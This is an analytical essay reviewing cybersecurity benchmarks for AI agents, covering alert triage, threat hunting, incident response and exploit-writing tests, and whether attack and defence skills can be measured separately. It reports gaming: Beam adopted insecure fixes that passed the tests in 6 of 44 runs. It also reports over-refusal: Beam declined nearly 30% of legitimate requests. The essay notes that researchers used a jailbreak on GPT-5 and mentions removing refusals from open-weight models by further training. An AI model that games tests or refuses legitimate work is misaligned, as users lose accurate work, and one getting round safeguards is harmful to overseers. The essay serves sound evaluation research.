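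The miss rates also count alerts rather than attacks, and one attack can set off many alerts. Directory enumeration, in which an attacker requests a long list of likely web addresses to see which exist, caused 126 of the 225 attack alerts. A scan of WordPress, a program for running websites, caused another 94. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the enumeration alerts and 47 of the WordPress alerts, so an analyst would have learned of both scans despite the 40% miss rate. Two alerts came from the intruder gaining administrator rights, which is far more serious than a scan, but they make up less than 1% of the recall score.

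Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work between several agents. An investigator searches the logs and proposes a verdict. A challenger, which sees the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge makes the final decision, and needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same model and the same alerts, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts (18.4% of the total), of which only 12 were harmless.

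In the paper's figures, the judge overturned 31 of the investigator's verdicts, all of them escalations of harmless alerts. The investigator had therefore already flagged all 218 attack alerts that AIDA caught, so the challenger can't explain the drop in misses. The later steps cut false alarms from 43 to 12. The judge probably made most of that reduction, because removing the challenger in a separate run on 300 alerts barely changed F1 (0.946 instead of 0.952).

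The investigator's instructions may explain much of its lead over Direct-Prompt, which had the same model and search tools. The investigator is told that closing a real alert is the worse mistake, that an empty search doesn't prove an alert harmless, and that a scan may leave no evidence except the alert itself. The paper doesn't include the instructions for the five standard designs, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if those designs had the same warnings.

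### A shortcut through ALERT-BENCH

Nearly all the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH come from scans, and the paper's breakdown by detection rule shows how easily a program could pick them out. One rule fires when a web server returns a 400 error, which means that it could not handle a request. Another fires when the same source causes several such errors. These rules produced 187 and 33 of the attack alerts, and no harmless ones. Suppose a program escalates every alert from these two rules and closes everything else:

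Recall = 220 ÷ 225 = 97.8%

Precision = 220 ÷ 220 = 100%

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.978 ÷ (1 + 0.978) = 0.989

The program would beat AIDA's F1 of 0.958 without reading any logs. The comparison is unfair, because nobody could choose the two rules without first seeing the labels, and neither AIDA nor the standard designs had the labels. The rules would also fail on most real networks, where broken links and badly written applications cause web errors all day. But a high score on this sample doesn't show that a system investigates well, because a system that simply flags web errors as suspicious would score almost as high.

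AIDA did much worse on the five alerts that came from neither of the two large scans, missing all three from scanning for open services and one of the two in which the intruder gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a reliable rate. Three of AIDA's seven misses were also nearly impossible to catch, because their log lines differed from harmless ones only in the time and process number.

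A second scenario, with 337 alerts, offers a partial check. Twenty of the alerts came from an attack that included password cracking and data theft as well as scanning. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, although the recordings come from the same family of datasets. Future versions of ALERT-BENCH could remove the shortcut by including more rules that fire on both attacks and ordinary activity. They could also include the score of a program that looks only at the rule number, to show how much the investigation adds.

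### One real alert in 1,000

In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of the alerts are real. Tsegai and colleagues themselves note that analysts handle tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed break-ins. The share of escalations that are real depends on recall (r), the share of harmless alerts that the system escalates (f) and the base rate (b):

Precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

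In the benchmark, AIDA escalated 96.9% of the real alerts and 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, or about 1.2%. If one alert in 1,000 is real, then 100,000 alerts include 100 real ones. At these rates, AIDA would escalate about 97 of them along with about 1,173 harmless ones, so only 8% of its escalations would be real, compared with 95% in the benchmark.

The table applies the same arithmetic to Direct-Prompt, whose published scores imply a single false alarm, and to AIDA's investigator working alone.

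| System | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Escalations per 100,000 alerts | Share of those that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 of 225 | 1 of 1,022 | 157 | 38% |
| AIDA's investigator alone | 7 of 225 | 43 of 1,022 | 4,300 | 2% |
| AIDA | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 | 1,270 | 8% |

At this base rate the ranking by F1 reverses, with Direct-Prompt scoring 0.46 and AIDA 0.14. A security team might still prefer AIDA, because it would find 37 more attack alerts for about 1,100 more escalations, or about 30 extra escalations for each extra attack alert. If an analyst needs ten minutes per escalation, each extra attack alert would take about five hours of work to find. That would be worthwhile if the alert revealed an intruder with administrator rights, but not if it only repeated earlier warnings about the same scan.

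The table also shows that the judge is useful, although it recovered no missed attacks. It removed 31 false alarms from the sample. At that rate, it would spare the team about 3,000 escalations in every 100,000 alerts.

These projections are rough because three detection rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts in the sample, and a real network has many more sources of false alarms. The sample is also too small to measure very low rates. For half of its escalations to be real at this base rate, AIDA would have to escalate only about one harmless alert in 1,000. Direct-Prompt escalated one of 1,022, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.5%.

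Running AIDA with GPT-4.1 costs about 11 cents per alert, so 100,000 alerts would cost around $11,000. A much smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, matched GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.952 on the 300-alert subset, which suggests that a team might be able to use a far cheaper model. The choice of model still matters, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098 in the same system.

### When the evaluator supplies the evidence

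Models do better at triage when they are given the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes SIABench, which includes 135 triage tasks. Each gives the agent an alert and a recording of the network traffic that caused it, and asks whether the alert is real. On a set of 50 real and 50 false alerts, GPT-5 was right 98% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 96%. On a second set of 30 false alerts and five real ones, GPT-5 again recognised every false alert but missed one real attack.

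GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 80 false alerts, but a system that wrongly escalates 3.7% of false alerts would also do this about one time in 20. At that rate, if one alert in 1,000 were real, only about one escalation in 40 would be real. A balanced set of 100 alerts is a reasonable test of whether a model can read network traffic, but it is a poor guide to how the model would perform on a busy network.

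SIABench also has 25 longer investigations, with 229 questions covering memory dumps, malware, phishing emails and recorded network traffic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, correctly answering an average of 81.7% of the questions per incident, but it got every question right in only eight of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and got every question right in five. Agents miss some questions partly because the questions build on each other. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic can't answer later questions about what the PDF does.

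The questions in SIABench come from public training exercises, and Jajodia and colleagues rewrote them to give less away. In one case, the agent was originally asked which address was responsible for a port scan, in which an attacker tests many ports to see which are open. Now it is first asked whether there is any evidence of a scan. This is better, but the agent still learns from the question that it should look for port scans, a hint it would not get in a real intrusion. Memorised answers seem to be less of a problem, since GPT-5 correctly answered 17 of 20 questions from exercises published after its training data ended. The researchers had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules, to get GPT-5 through every scenario, so its scores show what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user would get.

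Other tests also guide the agent with questions. CyberSOCEval (Deason and colleagues, 2025) covers malware analysis and the interpretation of threat reports. Jajodia and colleagues describe its threat-report questions as multiple-choice, and an agent can answer those without deciding which logs to search.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) requires more searching. It has 7,542 questions about attacks on a test account in Microsoft's cloud, and the agent must query 57 tables of logs to answer them. To write the questions, the researchers drew a graph of each attack, linking items such as an alert, an account and an address. A model then turned pairs of linked items into questions, giving one item as background and asking for the other. The answers are therefore easy to check, but each question starts the agent at a known point in the attack. Even so, the best model earned only 0.606 of the available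 reward in 2025.

Newer models have done better on similar tasks, including the Boss of the SOC exercise, where Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4% of the points. The questions are different, though, so the gap in scores doesn't measure only progress.

### Hunting without a question

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests threat hunting, where the agent has no question to start from. The agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and has to find the malicious ones by writing database queries. The records come from recordings of 106 real attack procedures, with the times and names changed so that each simulated campaign looks new. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar tested five models in April 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged an average of only 3.8% of the malicious events, and no run by any model found them all.

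To pass, a model needs at least 50% recall on every tactic, which Chona and colleagues call the minimum for running a security operations centre without supervision. A tactic is a type of goal that an attacker pursues, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. Opus 4.6 reached 50% on five of the 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none.

The 3.8% figure makes Opus 4.6 look weaker than the tactic results do. If the model reached 50% on five of 13 tactics, its average over the tactics is at least 19%. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports an average success rate of 46% for the same model. The two figures probably average over different things. Suppose an intruder's scan leaves 1,000 malicious records and a password theft leaves ten, and an agent flags five of the first and nine of the second. It has found 1.4% of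 the records, but its average over the two activities is 45%. A security team would usually prefer the average over activities, because a few records from each activity are enough to start an investigation. Opus 4.6 fails on either measure, though 46% is close to passing.

The benchmark's labels also complicate the result because they come from Sigma rules, a common format for the detection rules that monitoring programs already use. A conventional program running the same rules would presumably find nearly every event labeled malicious. The test therefore measures whether a model can rediscover what existing rules detect. A model gets no credit for finding intruders the rules miss, which is the main reason to hunt.

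Kumar also has a commercial interest in the benchmark, as co-founder and chief executive of Simbian, which sells AI agents for security operations and threat hunting. He argues that defence is fundamentally harder than attack, and told SecurityBrief that models need "a sophisticated harness" to defend. He says Simbian reaches 95% accuracy on its customers' systems using some of these techniques. That figure can't be compared with 3.8% because it measures accuracy, and a program that closes every alert can exceed 95% accuracy if real attacks are rare enough.

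Kumar may still be right that the harness matters. On ALERT-BENCH, the same model with the same search tools missed 40% of attack alerts in one design and 3% in another. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, letting the agent run a library of Sigma rules might raise its score a lot. A proper test would run the same models on the same campaigns in several harnesses, with and without such tools. Until someone publishes one, the 3.8% is best read as a result for one model in one harness, not as evidence that the model lacks the skill.

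Simbian later widened the test to 11 models and over 880 runs, and no model passed, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. All these results seem to date from April 2026, and there appear to be no published scores for the newer models that lead CWE-bench. Cost may also limit hunting with large models. MSSP Alert reports that Opus 4.6 found about three times as many malicious events as Gemini 3 Flash but cost 100 times as much.

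### Cleaning up a compromised machine

In *SecRespond*, a benchmark from July 2026, the agent knows that a break-in has happened. Wang, Chen and colleagues attacked ten cloud servers and saved a copy of each disk. In one case, the attacker guesses a password, installs a program that mines cryptocurrency and sets up three ways to restart it: a scheduled task, a login script and a system service. Security specialists call such arrangements persistence because they preserve the attacker's access after a restart or a partial clean-up. A responder who deletes the mining program but overlooks the login script may find the program running again the next day.

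The agent gets the server's disk, the alerts from a security product, and the results of scans for known flaws and weak settings. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions set off an alert, and the rest left only changed files and settings. The agent must report what happened and write a plan for repairing the server. Experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, such as finding a particular backdoor. Each checkpoint is worth up to three points for detection (finding the problem, giving evidence and identifying its cause) and up to two for the repair plan (the right step and a complete fix).

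Wang and colleagues ran 23 models in the OpenCode harness. The table shows results for five of them and, where reported, for a conventional automatic scan.

| System | Detection, overall | Repair plan, overall | Detection, persistence | Repair plan, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% | 79.0% | 46.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% | 68.4% | 46.7% |
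| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% | 48.7% | 24.1% |
| Conventional scan | – | – | 2.1% | – |

The comparison with the scan is the most encouraging result for defenders. The scan found almost none of the persistence, while even the weakest of the 23 models earned 38.4% of the points for detecting it. An agent that reads the whole disk can evidently find things that existing tools miss, an advantage that the Cyber Defense Benchmark cannot show.

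However, there was no server on which a model found everything that needed repair and planned how to fix it all. All 23 models scored lower on repair plans than on detection. Their first step was often right, such as killing a malicious process, but they left out later ones, such as replacing stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's connection or checking that the company's own service still ran. Partial scores make such plans look better than they are, because an intruder needs only one surviving backdoor to return. The best model earned less than half the points for planning the removal of persistence, so a team that followed its plan exactly would often leave the intruder a way back in.

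Opus 4.7 ranks first only because the researchers excluded a case that it refused on every attempt, a worm spreading through software packages, and averaged its scores over the other nine. If they counted the refusal as zero, as CWE-bench would, its detection score would fall to 71.1% and its planning score to 59.2%, and it would not lead on either measure.

The grading is also open to bias because the three models that graded the reports (Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) were among those being tested. Averaging the three judges' scores limits any favouritism, and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished near the bottom despite being a judge. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but no Qwen model was a judge.

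A bigger limitation is that the agents never repair anything. The disk is read-only, so the judges assess each written plan, and a faulty command could pass if it looks right. A stronger test would carry out the plan on a working copy of the server and restart it. The evaluator could then check whether the attacker's program comes back, whether the stolen password still works and whether customers can still use the service.

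## Whether defensive skill can be measured without measuring attack skill

SecRespond tests only defence, but its researchers first had to break into ten servers. Whether defensive skill can be measured without measuring attack skill therefore depends on the kind of separation someone wants. An evaluator may want a test that never asks the model to attack, because many models refuse. A team without attack specialists may want to build a test without attacking anything. A developer may want to know whether a model can be good at defence and bad at attack, since such a model would be safer to release.

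Tests that don't require the model to attack are common, but tests in which no one attacks at all are rare and mostly weak. It is still unknown how separate defensive and attack skills are in real models.

### Tests that never ask for an attack

CWE-bench requires a patch, ALERT-BENCH a verdict on an alert, and SHIELDS safer settings. Although none of these tasks requires an attack, an agent with a command line can write an exploit, run it against its own patch, and revise the patch until the exploit fails. An agent that writes good exploits can therefore outscore one that programs equally well but writes worse exploits.

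An evaluator can remove most of this advantage by giving every agent a working exploit. Running the test with and without the exploit would show how much each agent's repair score depends on its attack skill. The evaluator would then have to grade the patches with exploits the agents hadn't seen.

### Does repair require understanding the attack?

Someone might object that the wording of the task is superficial, because any model that can repair a flaw can also exploit it. The argument has two premises:

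1. To repair a flaw, a model has to understand how an attacker would exploit it.
2. A model that understands how an attacker would exploit a flaw can exploit it.

If both are true, every repair test also measures attack skill, and a high score is evidence of that skill even in a model that has never attacked anything.

A lot of routine defence doesn't require understanding the attack. A default-deny firewall, for example, blocks every connection except those the owner has listed. To write the list, an administrator has to know which services the company uses, but not how an attacker would exploit the others. Similarly, when the maintainers of a dependency (a library that a program relies on) publish a fixed version, an agent has to install it and repair whatever the new version breaks. The agent needs to know how the program uses the library, but not what the flaw was.

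Log triage takes some knowledge of attacks. An analyst who sees a server sending large files to an unknown address at night has to know that this can be a sign of data theft, but recognising a theft is different from being able to carry one out.

Repairing code is a harder case. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes a flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could make the library write a file outside the destination folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's path begins with the folder's path. But the check only compared characters, so when the destination was "photos", a path into a neighbouring folder called "photos-old" also passed. The developers fixed this more than nine years later.

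A programmer who knew the right way to compare paths could have avoided the mistake without imagining an attack. But someone who had tried to get around the 2016 check would probably have found the gap much sooner. Understanding the attack evidently helps with repairing code, but it isn't always necessary.

### From a crash to a working attack

The claim that understanding a flaw is enough to exploit it is easier to test. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) gave agents 898 past flaws from ordinary programs (520), the Linux kernel (193) and Chrome's V8 engine (185). For each flaw, an agent received a description and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to write an exploit that runs code the attacker has no permission to run. The agent had to retrieve a hidden flag to prove success, and another AI agent then checked that the exploit used the intended flaw.

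With standard protections switched off, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and the other four models exploited between 4 and 15 each.

Much of the work of exploiting a flaw comes after triggering a crash. On Wang and colleagues' CyberGym test, which requires only an input that triggers the flaw, Mythos Preview succeeds 83.1% of the time. ExploitGym includes 520 flaws in ordinary programs, most of them from the same collection as CyberGym's. Mythos Preview exploited only 107 of the 520 (21%), even though it started with the triggering input.

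Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, which would make the models look worse than they are. ExploitGym doesn't have a known exploit for every task, so nobody can say how many are impossible. But at least 239 are exploitable, because models exploited them, in some cases after six hours instead of two. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15 flaws in the two-hour test, or about 6% of those 239. It made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits after two hours.

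Attackers also need skills that repair tests don't measure. They have to get past standard protections that a programmer repairing a flaw can ignore. When the researchers switched these protections back on and reran the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's exploits fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Attackers can also choose which flaw to exploit. Mythos Preview retrieved the flag in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one it was given.

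*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests the same claim more strictly. Its agents get the published patch as well as a description of the flaw, so they start with the answer to a repair test. The benchmark has 41 recent flaws in V8 and gives an agent 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool use. All of V8's normal protections stay on. The automatic checks cover 16 abilities in five stages, so they show where a model gets stuck. The table shows how far the eight publicly available models got.

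| Stage | What the agent has to show | Results for the eight public models |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Its input runs the code that the patch changed | Nearly every flaw |
| Trigger | Its input makes the unpatched version misbehave | Often for WebAssembly flaws, rarely for compiler flaws |
| Limited control | It can read or change memory inside V8's sandbox | Several models on WebAssembly flaws, none on compiler flaws |
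| Wider control | It can read or change memory outside the sandbox | GPT-5.5, on one flaw |
| Takeover | It can redirect the program and run its own code | GPT-5.5, on the same flaw |

WebAssembly is a format for running compiled programs in a browser. The compiler flaws are in the part of V8 that speeds up JavaScript, and having the patch for them was often not enough even to cause a crash. GPT-5.5 ran its own code only in OpenAI's harness. Mythos Preview, which was not public at the time, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws without a special harness.

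Understanding a flaw was therefore not enough for the public models of May 2026 to exploit it. It may be closer to enough for the strongest models released since, such as GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on OpenAI's set of newer V8 flaws. So a good repair score is stronger evidence of attack skill in a model like Astra than it was in most models a few months earlier.

How much more skill it takes to exploit a flaw than to demonstrate it also depends on the type of flaw. ExploitGym and ExploitBench consist mostly of memory errors, where many difficult steps separate a crash from an attack. The plexus-utils flaw involves almost no such steps, because an archive that triggers it already writes a file where the attacker wants it. CWE-bench includes many flaws closer to this kind, and a model that can demonstrate one may need little further skill to exploit it.

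### Why evaluators still need attacks

Even when a task asks only for a repair, the evaluator usually grades it by running exploits or crashing inputs against the repaired software, as in CWE-bench, CyberStrike and PatchBench. The recordings used in ALERT-BENCH also required someone to carry out an attack.

Checklist scans need no attacks, but they can miss remaining weaknesses. The maintainers' tests in PVBench are better because they check whether the program does what it should. However, they are available only where maintainers wrote one for the flaw, and PVBench still replays a crash alongside them.

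Testing defences with weak attacks makes them look better than they are. A system built by Iranmanesh and colleagues repaired 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects and then attacked its own patches. In 41% of runs, it found another working exploit for the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original. An evaluator who had only the original exploit would have passed all of those patches. As patches improve, evaluators will need better attacks to tell which ones fully fix the flaw.

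A specialist can write an exploit once and anyone can then rerun it, so the evaluator doesn't have to write these attacks. But publishing exploits for real flaws can help attackers target unpatched machines, and models may learn the exploits in training. CWE-bench largely avoids the danger to real machines because it injects its flaws into copies of software, so its exploits should work only on those copies.

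### Whether attacking first leads to better repairs

P2Patch gives two agents different jobs. It works as follows:

1. The attacking agent gets a report of a suspected flaw and writes an input that demonstrates it. The system accepts the input only if it works when run.
2. The repairing agent changes the program until that input no longer works.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw in the repaired program.
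4. If it finds one, the repairing agent has to block that too, and the cycle repeats for a limited number of rounds.

Before accepting the final patch, the system reruns every exploit it has found and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything that worked before.

Iranmanesh and colleagues then graded each patch with exploits that neither agent had seen. P2Patch blocked 84.7% of the exploits that the developers' official fix also blocks, compared with 78.1% for Claude Code when it repaired the flaw in a single pass from the same report. Of the exploits that still worked after the official fix, such as the "photos-old" path in plexus-utils, P2Patch blocked 62.5% and Claude Code blocked 42.1%. Developers had later closed 14 such gaps themselves, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix.

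The improvement is substantial, particularly on exploits that the official fix missed. But the single-pass comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from writing an exploit before the repair, because P2Patch also attacks the finished patch, gives the repairing agent more chances to correct mistakes, and presumably uses more compute. The larger gain on exploits that the official fix missed suggests that attacking the patch helped, since that step looks for such gaps.

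The results also don't show that one model needs both skills. The repairing agent gets its exploits from the attacking agent, so a team could in principle pair a strong attacker with a repairer that can't attack.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, want to organise defence on a similar principle. They argue that because skilled labour is scarce, attackers have had to concentrate on a few valuable targets or use generic automated attacks. AI agents could tailor attacks to thousands of targets, and the attackers would profit even if few attempts succeeded. Zhuo and colleagues think developers' safeguards won't prevent this, because attackers can remove refusals from open-weight models through further training. They also argue that finding flaws doesn't show defenders how attacks will happen, so defenders need to use AI agents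 to attack their own systems before attackers do.

One proposal calls for tests that cover every stage of an attack and for agents that learn to attack through training instead of following fixed workflows. The attacking agents would stay inside isolated, audited networks. Developers would use the agents' findings to produce patches and regression tests, and to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws. They could then release these "defensive-only agents" to the public.

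Zhuo and colleagues concede that attack data is scarce and that keeping a skilled attacking agent out of the wrong hands would be difficult. They answer the objection that attackers may be slow to adopt unreliable agents by arguing that phishing kits and exploit frameworks were profitable even while unreliable. The worst risks may never appear if AI progress stalls, but Zhuo and colleagues consider it unwise to plan on a stall.

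These replies mostly concern how urgent the problem is. The proposal also depends on whether a defensive-only agent is possible, and the paper's own criticism of data filtering gives a reason to doubt that it is. The paper argues that removing examples of exploits from training data doesn't remove the ability to attack, because that ability comes from general reasoning and programming. An agent that can diagnose and repair difficult flaws would be strong in both. Its developer could restrict its tools, but anyone who downloaded the model could remove the restriction.

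A more modest version of the proposal, in which defenders use the findings of attacking agents, is better supported. P2Patch shows that exploits found by one agent can improve another agent's repairs. Defenders can use those findings whether or not anyone can build a capable model that is unable to attack.

### Testing whether the skills vary independently

Attack and defence scores would probably rise together even if the two skills had nothing specific in common, because strong models tend to do better at nearly everything. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. (A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) Researchers often explain such patterns by a general factor, a single underlying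 quantity that raises scores on most tests.

Burnell and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain many scores, and concluded that one factor wasn't enough. They found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Larger models scored higher on all three, but models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. Training may therefore be able to make abilities diverge, even though most of them improve with model size. The models are old and none of the tasks involved security, so these results are only an analogy for attack and defence.

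Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that analyses of this kind often mistake model size for ability. In a large set of benchmark results, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Kearns therefore models size separately, letting it influence abilities, which in turn influence scores. A study of attack and defence also needs to account for size, or it might find only that bigger models are better at both.

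The simplest precaution is to give every model an ordinary coding test and remove its influence from the comparison. If A is the attack score, D the defence score and G the general coding score, the correlation that remains is:

Partial correlation = (r_AD − r_AG × r_DG) ÷ √((1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_DG²))

Here r_AD is the ordinary correlation between attack and defence, and the other two terms are their correlations with coding. Suppose attack and defence have a correlation of 0.80, attack and coding 0.90, and defence and coding 0.85. These numbers are invented:

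Partial correlation = (0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) ÷ √(0.19 × 0.2775) = 0.15

If coding ability explains most of the strong relationship between attack and defence, that relationship would almost disappear after controlling for coding ability. A repair score would then add little information about attack skill beyond the coding score. If the partial correlation stayed high, the models would seem to share a security skill beyond ordinary coding, and defence tests would partly measure attack skill. A negative partial correlation would suggest that the two skills trade off against each other.

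Random noise in the security scores pushes the result towards zero, which makes offensive and defensive skills look more independent than they are. A poor coding test only partly controls for general ability, which usually makes the two skills look more closely linked than they are.

The number of models is a bigger problem. CWE-bench tested 11 agents. If a researcher found attack scores for all 11 and calculated a correlation of 0.6 with their repair scores, the true correlation could still be almost anything positive. The usual method converts the correlation r for n models to a different scale:

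z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.6 across 11 models, Fisher's z is 0.693, with a standard error of 0.354. The 95% interval for z runs from about 0 to 1.386, which corresponds to correlations from about 0 to 0.88. Controlling for coding ability widens the interval slightly. With 100 models, the interval for the correlation would be about 0.46 to 0.71. That would still be too narrow if many of the models were closely related, because successive versions from one company don't provide independent evidence.

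### The few models with both scores

Four models have published results on both ExploitGym and SecRespond, the test of investigating and cleaning up compromised servers.

| Model | Flaws exploited in ExploitGym, of 898 | Detection score in SecRespond | Repair-plan score in SecRespond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 54.8% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
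| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 76.3% | 59.2% |

The table covers only four models, which is too few to support any conclusion about whether the two skills are independent. The two weakest attackers wrote the best repair plans, while GPT-5.5 exploited at least ten times as many flaws as any of the others and came third in defence. With four models, an order at least this close to a complete reversal would occur by chance about one time in five. The tests also cover very different work, since exploiting memory errors has little in common with tracing an intruder through a server's files, and the comparison doesn't control for general coding ability.

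Refusals and differences in effort make even these few scores hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's safety filters disabled for approved research. When they restored the default filters, the filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the model had used any tools. GPT-5.5's score in the table could therefore be 120 or 0, depending on whether the account has the default filters. GLM-5.1 refused 23 tasks outright. Opus 4.7 often stopped early after classifying a flaw as unexploitable, and it spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7's score of seven may partly reflect how early it stopped.

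Refusals could also make strong defenders look like weak attackers, creating a false trade-off between the two skills. Refusals lower attack scores more than defence scores, and developers tend to put the strictest safeguards on their strongest models, which are also likely to be good defenders. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, for example, Claude Fable 5 did well on defence but scored zero on attack because of refusals.

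A bad harness makes attack and defence skills look more closely linked than they are, because a model that struggles to use its tools does badly at both. ExploitGym ran most models in their developers' own harnesses but ran GLM-5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, while SecRespond ran every model in OpenCode. Lee and Brumley point out that ExploitGym's two-hour limit favours models that respond quickly, since some got about eight times as many turns as others. They limit turns instead, and test models in a common harness, in that harness with coaching along the way, and in the developer's own harness. Coaching helped some models and hurt others.

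Running attack and defence tests in one harness, as Kassianik and colleagues did, is a better starting point than matching scores from separate papers. A study of whether the two skills are independent would also need a coding test, separate counts of refusals and many more models.

### Removing attack material from training

A developer could also test separability by changing what a model learns and then measuring both skills. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model whose training comes close to such an experiment. The company excluded operational attack material from the training data, including exploit collections, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods. It also trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests.

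It isn't clear how thorough the exclusion was. For the first and largest stage of training, the report mentions filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters tailored to individual harms to future models. This is consistent with the exclusion if the company removed attack material mainly from later stages, but Beam could then have learned a good deal about attacks from ordinary web pages and code.

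Beam can still attack. In 50 private capture-the-flag challenges, it solved nine of the 14 easy ones and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert one. Only one other model solved at least as many of the 14 hard ones. Reflection AI describes these results as materially in line with comparable open-weight models. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, Beam's average success rate on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60% by category, but it completed none of the longer scenarios from start to finish.

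These results fit Zhuo and colleagues' view that attack skill comes largely from general ability. They would also fit if the filter had removed very little. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without an unfiltered version of Beam to compare. The refusal training could also have lowered the attack scores.

The report's safety chapter doesn't test repair, hardening or triage, so it doesn't show how much defensive skill Beam kept. The closest result comes from a test of whether models cut corners, which measures care more than skill. In 6 of 44 runs, Beam adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests. Reflection AI still cites an open release's benefit to defenders as one reason it rates Beam's cyber risk as limited.

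Beam's refusals might reduce that benefit. Across all sensitive topics, it answered only 70.8% of the requests that Reflection AI considers legitimate. A defensive test of Beam would therefore have to count refusals separately.

A developer could measure the filter's effect by training two smaller copies of a model on data that differs only in whether the attack material is included, then testing both before any refusal training. If the filtered copy scored 20 points lower on attack but only two points lower on repair and on ordinary coding, filtering would have separated the skills to a useful degree. It would not have separated them if all three scores fell by similar amounts or none changed.

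## Whether attack scores and defence scores can be compared

Comparing an attack score with a defence score is much harder than comparing filtered and unfiltered copies of a model on the same tests. If an agent scores 70% on attack and 50% on defence, the attack tasks may have been easier, come with better hints or had a more lenient pass mark. On PatchBench, Codex scored 97.2% when the verifier reran only the original crash and 59.2% when it applied every check, so an attack score of 70% would be lower than the first defence score but higher than the second.

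### Five flawed handlers

Even on equally hard tasks, attackers and defenders need different success rates. Suppose a web application has five handlers (pieces of code that each respond to one kind of request, such as a login or an upload), and each has a flaw. A defending agent fixes each flaw with probability 0.9, and an attacking agent exploits each with probability 0.3. If the attempts are independent:

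Defender fixes all five: 0.9⁵ = 59%

Attacker gets through at least one: 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

The defender succeeds on each handler three times as often as the attacker but is less likely to reach its overall goal. It would have to fix each flaw about 96% of the time to match the attacker's 83% chance of reaching its own.

However, the 83% applies to an application that nobody has repaired. If the defender works first, a handler lets the attacker in only if the defender misses the flaw and the attacker exploits it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03:

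Attacker gets through after the repairs: 1 − 0.97⁵ = 14%

The repairs cut the chance of a break-in from 83% to 14%, even though the defender leaves at least one flaw 41% of the time. If the attacker's success rate doubles to 0.6, the chance of a break-in rises to 27%. Halving the defender's miss rate to 0.05 brings it back to 14%. The chance of a break-in therefore reflects both skills on one scale, but an evaluator can't work it out from two separate benchmark scores.

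These results depend heavily on the independence assumption. If all five handlers contained copies of the same faulty function, an agent that could fix one could probably fix them all. The defender's 59% would then rise towards 90%, and the attacker's 83% would fall towards 30%.

### Giving both sides the same flaw

An evaluator can remove some of the differences between the tests by using the same flaws for both sides. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, did this with 25 real software systems and 40 bug bounties, which are payments that organisations make to outsiders who report flaws. Each flaw gives rise to three tasks:

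- In Detect, the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, and has to find a flaw and write an exploit for it.
- In Exploit, the agent also gets the bug report and a program that checks whether its exploit works.
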